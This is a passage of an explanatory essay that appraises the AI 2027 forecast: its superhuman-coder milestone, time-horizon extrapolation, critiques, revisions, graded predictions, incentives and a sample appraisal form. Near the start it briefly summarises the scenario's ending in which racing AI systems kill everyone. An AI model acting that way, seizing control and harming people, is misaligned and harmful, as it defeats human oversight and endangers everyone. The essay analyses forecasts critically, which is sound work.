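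An advocate and a sceptic can each pick a row and honestly say that the number comes from history. Averaging all six rows, which gives 45 per cent, doesn't solve the problem, because the average changes whenever somebody adds a seventh. An assessor can instead ask whether the cases in a class had the same causes as the new one. The 6 per cent figure fails that test badly, because it comes from counting one fact, that human-level AI did not exist by 2012, fifteen times. Counting years is better, but it leaves out the growth in money, people and computing that most forecasters think drives progress. Counting effort includes that growth but depends on the false assumption that ideas don't get harder to find. The computing innovations of 1967 followed an already visible trend, as AI does now, but most were modest extensions of existing machines, so 80 per cent is too high for AGI.

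That leaves a wide range, perhaps 30 to 70 per cent, and the recent panels are a reason to lean towards its upper half. Their misses should count for a lot in a forecast about test scores in 2028 but for less in one about 2045, since the tournament found no link between accuracy on short-term questions and views about the distant future. The failed dates from before 2012 should barely affect the estimate, and are better evidence that a confident date with no model behind it is worth very little.

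A singularity needs more than AGI, though. Someone who gives AGI by 2045 a 60 per cent chance still has to estimate how likely AGI, if it arrives, is to transform human affairs by the same date. Hinton's forecast about radiologists and Wise's old predictions are reasons to set that second probability well below what the technology alone would suggest. If it is 40 per cent, the probability of a singularity by 2045 is 24 per cent. No reference class can supply the second probability, because none of these records contains a case in which machines took over the work of improving themselves. An assessor has to estimate it from the returns to automated research and how much chips, experiments and institutions would slow that research down.

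## A full appraisal worked through: the AI 2027 forecast

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). It is a month-by-month story about the arrival of superintelligence, accompanied by the simulations behind its dates. The story follows a fictional company called OpenBrain, which automates its own programming early in 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of that year. In one of the two endings, the companies race on and AI systems eventually kill everyone. In the other, a slowdown leads to a more hopeful outcome.

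Almost a million people visited the AI 2027 website in the first few weeks. The forecast is a good one to try the whole procedure on because it is influential and combines a vivid story with a quantitative model.

### The claim and its probability

The story rests on two separate forecasts, one of when an AI company will have a "superhuman coder" and one of how quickly superintelligence would follow. In the story, the coder arrives in March 2027 and superintelligence about nine months later. Someone could accept the coder's date and still reject the rapid takeoff, which depends much more on the returns to research effort.

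*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines the superhuman coder strictly. An AI company must be able to use 5 per cent of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers. Each agent must do the coding work of AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The agents do not have to decide which experiments are worth running.

AI 2027 forecasts the date with two models, then adjusts the results for what the models leave out. Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch also gave estimates. The dates below are medians and assume no catastrophe, deliberate slowdown or serious supply chain disruption.

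| Forecaster | Time-horizon model | Benchmarks-and-gaps model | Overall forecast | 80% range for the overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 |
| Jurkovic | 2027 | 2027 | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 |
| FutureSearch | none | 2032 | 2033 | 2027 to after 2050 |

So 2027 was the authors' most likely single year, but it was nobody's overall median in this table. Naming a most likely year is a much weaker claim than giving a median. Suppose a forecaster gives 12 per cent to 2026, 16 per cent to 2027, 13 per cent to 2028, 10 per cent to 2029, and spreads the other 49 per cent over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, and the chance that 2027 is right is about one in six.

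According to AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), the story's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing, but the authors' medians were somewhat later by publication. The website did not prominently explain this until November 2025, seven months after the launch. The supporting research had included a table of the medians from the start, but the title, with its single year, was bound to reach more people.

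AI 2027 gives no probability for its scenario as a whole. The closest estimate came in June 2025, when Lifland said his updated models gave a roughly 25 to 40 per cent chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027.

### How the timelines model worked

Both models use METR's time horizon, a measure of the length of task that AI can complete. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, has AI systems attempt the same tasks, and finds the task length at which the systems succeed at a given rate. A system with an 80 per cent time horizon of 15 minutes succeeds four times out of five on tasks that take a skilled person 15 minutes. The horizon is measured in the time people take, and an AI system may finish the same task much faster.

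The horizon at 50 per cent success doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and about every three and a half months from 2024 on, though METR had few data points for the later period. Lifland and Jurkovic chose a doubling time of 4.5 months and started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80 per cent horizon of 15 minutes.

They then needed a finishing line. METR's tasks are tidier than real research, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people METR timed were neither top experts nor familiar with the code. To allow for this, Lifland required a horizon of ten years of work, with an 80 per cent range from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic required a month and a half. (A year of work here is 2,000 hours.)

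Going from 15 minutes to ten years takes about 16.3 doublings. At a steady 4.5 months each, that is 73 months, which leads from March 2025 to April 2031. But Lifland gave a 45 per cent probability to a curve on which every doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T₀ and each later one is shorter by a share s, then n doublings take

T₀ × (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ) / s

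With s at 10 per cent, the same 16.3 doublings take 37 months, so the date is April 2028. The assumed shrinkage alone brings the date forward by three years. The table shows how many months after March 2025 the horizon reaches various lengths.

| Each doubling takes | 1.5 months of work | 10 years | 1,200 years | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% longer | 71 | 168 | 365 | never |
| the same time | 45 | 73 | 104 | never |
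| 5% less | 36 | 51 | 63 | 90 |
| 10% less | 29 | 37 | 41 | 45 |
| 15% less | 24 | 28 | 29 | 30 |

If AI's time horizon doubles at a steady rate, raising the horizon required for a superhuman coder from ten years to 1,200 years delays the coder's arrival by 31 months. If each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last, the same change delays it by four months. Nobody knows what horizon is required, but it hardly matters in the second case, because the curve reaches infinity in December 2028 whatever the requirement.

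Lifland and Jurkovic gave two main reasons for expecting each doubling to take less time than the last. Recent progress had been faster than the long-run trend, and for people, going from one-month to two-month tasks seems to take less new skill than going from one-day to two-day tasks. They admitted that the second reason might not apply to AI. Neither reason supports a figure of 10 per cent over 5 or 15.

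Lifland put more weight on the other model, benchmarks and gaps. It starts when AI systems match the best human experts on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that METR gave people eight hours to do, and adds the time needed to get from there to real work in an AI company. At the 2024 pace of progress, Lifland's central estimates were 18 months for longer tasks, 3 for larger codebases, 6 for working without automatic feedback, 1.4 for handling several projects at once, 1.7 for the company's specialised work, 6.9 for becoming fast and cheap enough, and 5.5 for anything not listed.

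Those gaps total about 42 months, compared with about 33 for Jurkovic and about 75 for FutureSearch. Medians of skewed distributions don't strictly add up, but the totals are good enough for this comparison. The forecasters disagreed most about working without feedback, for which Jurkovic allowed 3 months and FutureSearch 18. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*, in which FutureSearch explains its later dates, adds that someone has to divide a project among a team of agents and combine their work. Most of these numbers are opinions entered into a model, because nobody has a benchmark for them yet.

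A critic quoted in *Comments on AI 2027* objects that people tend to discover new gaps as soon as AI crosses the old ones. *Comments on AI 2027* replies that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from superhuman coding, but concedes that people once thought a machine would need general intelligence to play chess. Lifland allows 5.5 months for such unknown gaps, which is quite short given that history.

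Finally, both models speed up progress as AI begins to help with the research. In Lifland's median estimate, algorithms are improving 8.5 times as fast as they would without AI by the time the superhuman coder arrives. The speedup also applies to the curve with steady doublings, so the "exponential" version of the forecast was faster than exponential too.

### The critique and the replies

In June 2025 titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that pseudonym, went through the code and pointed out in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) that the shrinking curve always reaches infinity after T₀/s, whatever the starting horizon. A Reddit user had tried changing that horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for the superhuman coder stayed in 2026, though the median moved to 2035. On the shrinking curve alone, by the formula above, this change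 delays the ten-year horizon by only eight months, so that curve fails the earlier test of whether a date moves when the data do.

Lifland answered that anyone who lowers the starting point that far should also lower the probability of shrinkage, because the case for shrinkage is stronger for long tasks. That is reasonable, but it means the forecast depends mostly on the judgement about shrinkage and very little on the starting measurement.

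titotal found other problems:

- The write-up fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation never used it. The forecasters had typed in their own dates.
- Run backwards, the model implied that AI research was going about 66 per cent faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of the help from AI was 3 to 30 per cent.
- A graph that the team had shared widely as the forecast did not come from the model.
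- Two formulas with three adjustable numbers each fitted METR's 11 data points about equally well. One gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months.

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty. They agreed that the graph was unrepresentative, dropped one of their arguments for shrinkage, and accepted that RE-Bench perhaps didn't belong in the model. They still considered a superhuman coder by 2027 a serious possibility, and Lifland put the probability above 10 per cent even without any built-in shrinkage. They also defended using judgement where data were missing, and called their model the least bad one available.

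*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* traces much of the dispute to how closely a model has to match past data, and argues that titotal's standard is sometimes too strict. That is probably true for a model meant only to show that an early date is possible, but not for one that people cite for a specific year. Calling a model the "least bad" is also a weak defence, because a forecaster can always publish a wide range without a simulation.

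Lifland had already revised the models in May, after suggestions from another reader, Peter Johnson. The median moved from August 2027 to February 2029 in the time-horizon model and from December 2028 to March 2030 in the other. The biggest change was a better treatment of diminishing returns, which added 13 months to one and 8 to the other. In December 2025 the team also disclosed a bug. In a typical run, AI halfway to the superhuman coder should have made algorithmic progress 1.87 times as fast, but the code made it 3.06 times as fast. Correcting the bug moved the median by about nine months.

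titotal drew six curves that arguably fitted the data. Two of them reached Jurkovic's threshold of about 240 hours in mid-2026, including the team's own shrinking curve with AI speed-ups and Jurkovic's central estimates. METR's figure in May 2026 was 3.1 hours, so both curves have failed.

A shrinking doubling time without the speed-ups did better, giving 2.9 hours for May 2026, against 2.2 hours for steady doubling every 4.5 months. But steady doubling every 3.85 months gives 3.1 hours, and METR had changed its set of tasks in the meantime. Fourteen months of data are not enough to distinguish a shrinking doubling time from a constant one a little shorter than 4.5 months.

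### Later models and moving dates

In November 2025 the AI critic Gary Marcus announced in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that the forecast was dead and that artificial general intelligence was "NOT in fact coming" in President Trump's second term. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a later Romanian press report based on *The Guardian*, gave the new dates as the early 2030s for AI that programs on its own and 2034 for superintelligence. Kokotajlo said more mildly that his forecasts had been later than 2027 at publication and were now a bit later still.

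The new dates came from a rebuilt model with a new milestone, the "automated coder". An AI system reaches it when the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This milestone is somewhat easier to reach than the superhuman coder, so the old and new dates are not directly comparable. It is also hard to observe, because no company is likely to face that choice.

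AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder back from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to the news site AI Productivity (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and added two methods that don't use time horizons. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers.

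Readers can check the speed-up method by hand. If AI makes programmers u times as fast today, the automated coder needs a speed-up of U, and the excess over 1 doubles every D months, the wait is

D × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's central values were 2 for u, 20 for U and 5 months for D, which give 21 months, or May 2028. The weak input is u. Anthropic's staff put their speed-up at about 4 in a survey, while a METR study measured 1.04 to 1.2. METR thinks its figure is too low because people who found AI useful were less likely to take part. Setting u to 1.2 moves the date to May 2029. Keeping u at 2 but using a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the surveys suggest, moves it to November 2027.

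Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date. The agreement is some evidence for that date, but the same few people chose the inputs for all three. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that they may have unconsciously leaned towards what they already believed, and that Lifland had seen the results of the simple calculation before choosing his numbers.

METR's report on Anthropic changed the mood in November 2026. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) recounts that four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company. The pace of progress there had roughly doubled, which they attributed mostly to help from AI. Kokotajlo wrote that "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". TheZvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thought some people were overreacting, and put the chance of AI that can fully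 automate AI research arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, lower than the project's figure.

Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes. But Kokotajlo's expected date has moved by about two years within twelve months, so an assessor should assume it could easily move that far again, in either direction.

### Grading the predictions for 2025 and 2026

Most of the grading has come from the authors. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared each measurable prediction with the outcome and worked out how fast reality was moving relative to the story. Their overall answer in February 2026 was 65 per cent. The main measurable items, with one from their August update, were these:

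| Item | In the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead over the nearest rivals, late 2025 | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
| Lag of the best Chinese models, mid-2026 | about 6 months | about 7 months |

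The result for METR's time horizon depends heavily on which version of the forecast it is compared with. The time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a typical model run in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, and at 0.66 times the pace shown in the faulty graph that the team had publicised. Both figures are correct, but anyone who had judged the forecast by the public graph would have called it a miss.

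The total also depends on the method of averaging. Averaging by category gives 58 to 66 per cent, while the individual predictions have a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84. The authors preferred to average by category because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, a defensible choice that gave them a less favourable result.

By August the estimate had risen to between 70 and 90 per cent. Part of the rise may have come from dropping the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the SWE-bench miss, though some predictions about computing power that had mostly gone well were dropped too. The worst remaining result was for public attention to AI, where the survey the authors had chosen showed no increase. In the comments on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they suggested leaving that item out because public attention doesn't make AI improve faster. That is true, but it would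 have been better to exclude the item before seeing the result.

The plot has been less accurate than the numbers. In the mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", the Chinese state merges its AI projects and prioritizes getting chips, but the authors see no sign that this has happened. The leading companies are also less secure than the story predicted. However, the story correctly described 2025's AI agents as impressive but unreliable, and its early-2026 chapter on automated coding was also accurate.

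In AI 2027, the leading company has $55 billion in yearly revenue at the end of 2026, and AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast. OpenAI and Anthropic together had passed $100 billion by July, so the larger of them had at least $50 billion. METR's rough doubling at Anthropic is close to 1.9, although it measures something slightly different.

The authors convert the observed pace into a date by lengthening the scenario's timeline in proportion. At 75 per cent of the scenario's speed, the automated coder arrives in mid-2027, and at 60 per cent, in early 2028. This method works only if the scenario gets the relative timing of events right. Revenue and benchmark results from 2025 and 2026 test the early part of the scenario, in which progress is fast but familiar. They provide very little evidence about whether nine months is enough to get from automated coding to superintelligence, the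 claim that made the forecast famous.

Naam's outside check, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is less favourable. It uses data that OpenAI and Google have released about how their own staff use AI. On real work at OpenAI, the length of task that AI completed 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either the story or METR's trend implies. Naam had no comparable figures for Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration. Both findings may be right, because METR based its estimate on well-specified tests and real projects are messier.

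Kokotajlo's supporters also point to his 2021 essay, "What 2026 Looks Like". Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes it as a slightly garbled but basically reasonable history of the next four years, written when chatbots hardly existed. The essay's success counts in his favour. But Scott Alexander, who wrote that description, is a co-author of AI 2027, and people remember the essay because it turned out well.

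### Incentives on both sides

Marcus called forecasts like this one "practically marketing materials" for OpenAI and Anthropic, which raise money on the promise that powerful AI is close. The companies may well benefit from the forecast, but that is a poor explanation of why Kokotajlo believes it. According to Sözcü's *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, a Turkish news report, he risked about $2 million in shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI when he left. OpenAI later let him keep the shares. His refusal is good evidence that he is sincere, though he could still be wrong. His group does depend on public attention, which alarming dates attract.

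Critics have reputations to protect too. Marcus has argued publicly for years that current AI is overrated, and saying otherwise would hurt his reputation. titotal had less at stake but declined to offer a rival forecast, so nobody can compare titotal's accuracy with the team's. METR can see only what the companies allow. Anthropic removed the most important evidence from METR's report, saying that this evidence could help competitors, so outsiders cannot check the finding that changed so many forecasts in November.

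Researchers divide along similar lines. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025 and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading companies. The staff have more to gain from the idea, but they also see unreleased models, and the interviews can't show which explains the difference. Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part.

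### Where two fair assessors could differ

Suppose Dora and Emil both read all of this in December 2026. They agree on the claim, the arithmetic and the record so far, and they set aside the possibility of a deliberate slowdown.

Dora thinks METR's researchers saw enough at Anthropic to be believed, despite the redactions. She gives the automated coder a 60 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2027. If it does, it will probably have only a few months left to produce superintelligence that year. In February, Kokotajlo's median estimate for that step was about one year, so she gives superintelligence a 25 per cent chance of following in time. Her probability for superintelligence by the end of 2027 is therefore 0.6 × 0.25, or 15 per cent.

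Emil gives more weight to Naam's figures, because they come from real work, and he discounts evidence he can't inspect. He notices that Halstead, one of the team's own forecasters, put the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 at only 60 per cent in August. He settles on a 30 per cent chance by the end of 2027. He uses Lifland's median of about two years for the next step and gives that step a 10 per cent chance, which makes 3 per cent overall.

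Their final answers differ by a factor of five, although neither has made a mistake. Half a page of unredacted data from Anthropic might bring them closer on the coder. They would still disagree about the takeoff, because no company has yet automated its research and shown how long the remaining steps take.

### The appraisal form

| Heading | Entry for AI 2027, December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claim | By 31 December 2027 the leading AI company would sooner lose its human programmers than its AI ones, and superintelligence exists. A deliberate slowdown voids the forecast. Auditors with inside access would have to judge it. |
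| Basis | A trend (METR's time horizon), a mechanism (AI speeding up AI research) and a good deal of opinion about the gaps between tests and real work. The story adds no evidence. |
| Decisive assumption | Progress accelerates, through shrinking doubling times, help from AI, or both. |
| Sensitivity | High. Shrinkage of 10 per cent per doubling moves the coder by three years in the simple model. Removing AI's help moved Lifland's median by four years in the other. |
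| Story effects | The title turned a most likely year into what looked like a firm date. Each added event, such as China's awakening, makes the whole story less probable, as the conjunction rule requires. |
| Track record | About 70 to 90 per cent of the predicted pace, by the authors' own grading. Good on revenue and coding, poor on geopolitics and public attention. The takeoff is untested. |
| Incentives | Forecasters gain attention from early dates and critics from failed ones. AI companies control the best evidence. |
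| Early signs for | An 80 per cent time horizon near 120 hours, which the story's pace implies for the end of 2026. (From May's 3.1 hours, that means a doubling about every six weeks.) Task lengths in real work catching up with those in tests. AI choosing the experiments as well as running them. |
| Early signs against | Doubling times that lengthen over several releases. A research speed-up that stays near two through mid-2027. |
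| Probability | Automated coder by the end of 2027: 30 to 60 per cent, because coding is advancing fast but real work lags behind the tests. Superintelligence by then: 3 to 15 per cent, because it also needs a very quick takeoff. The plot as written: close to zero. |
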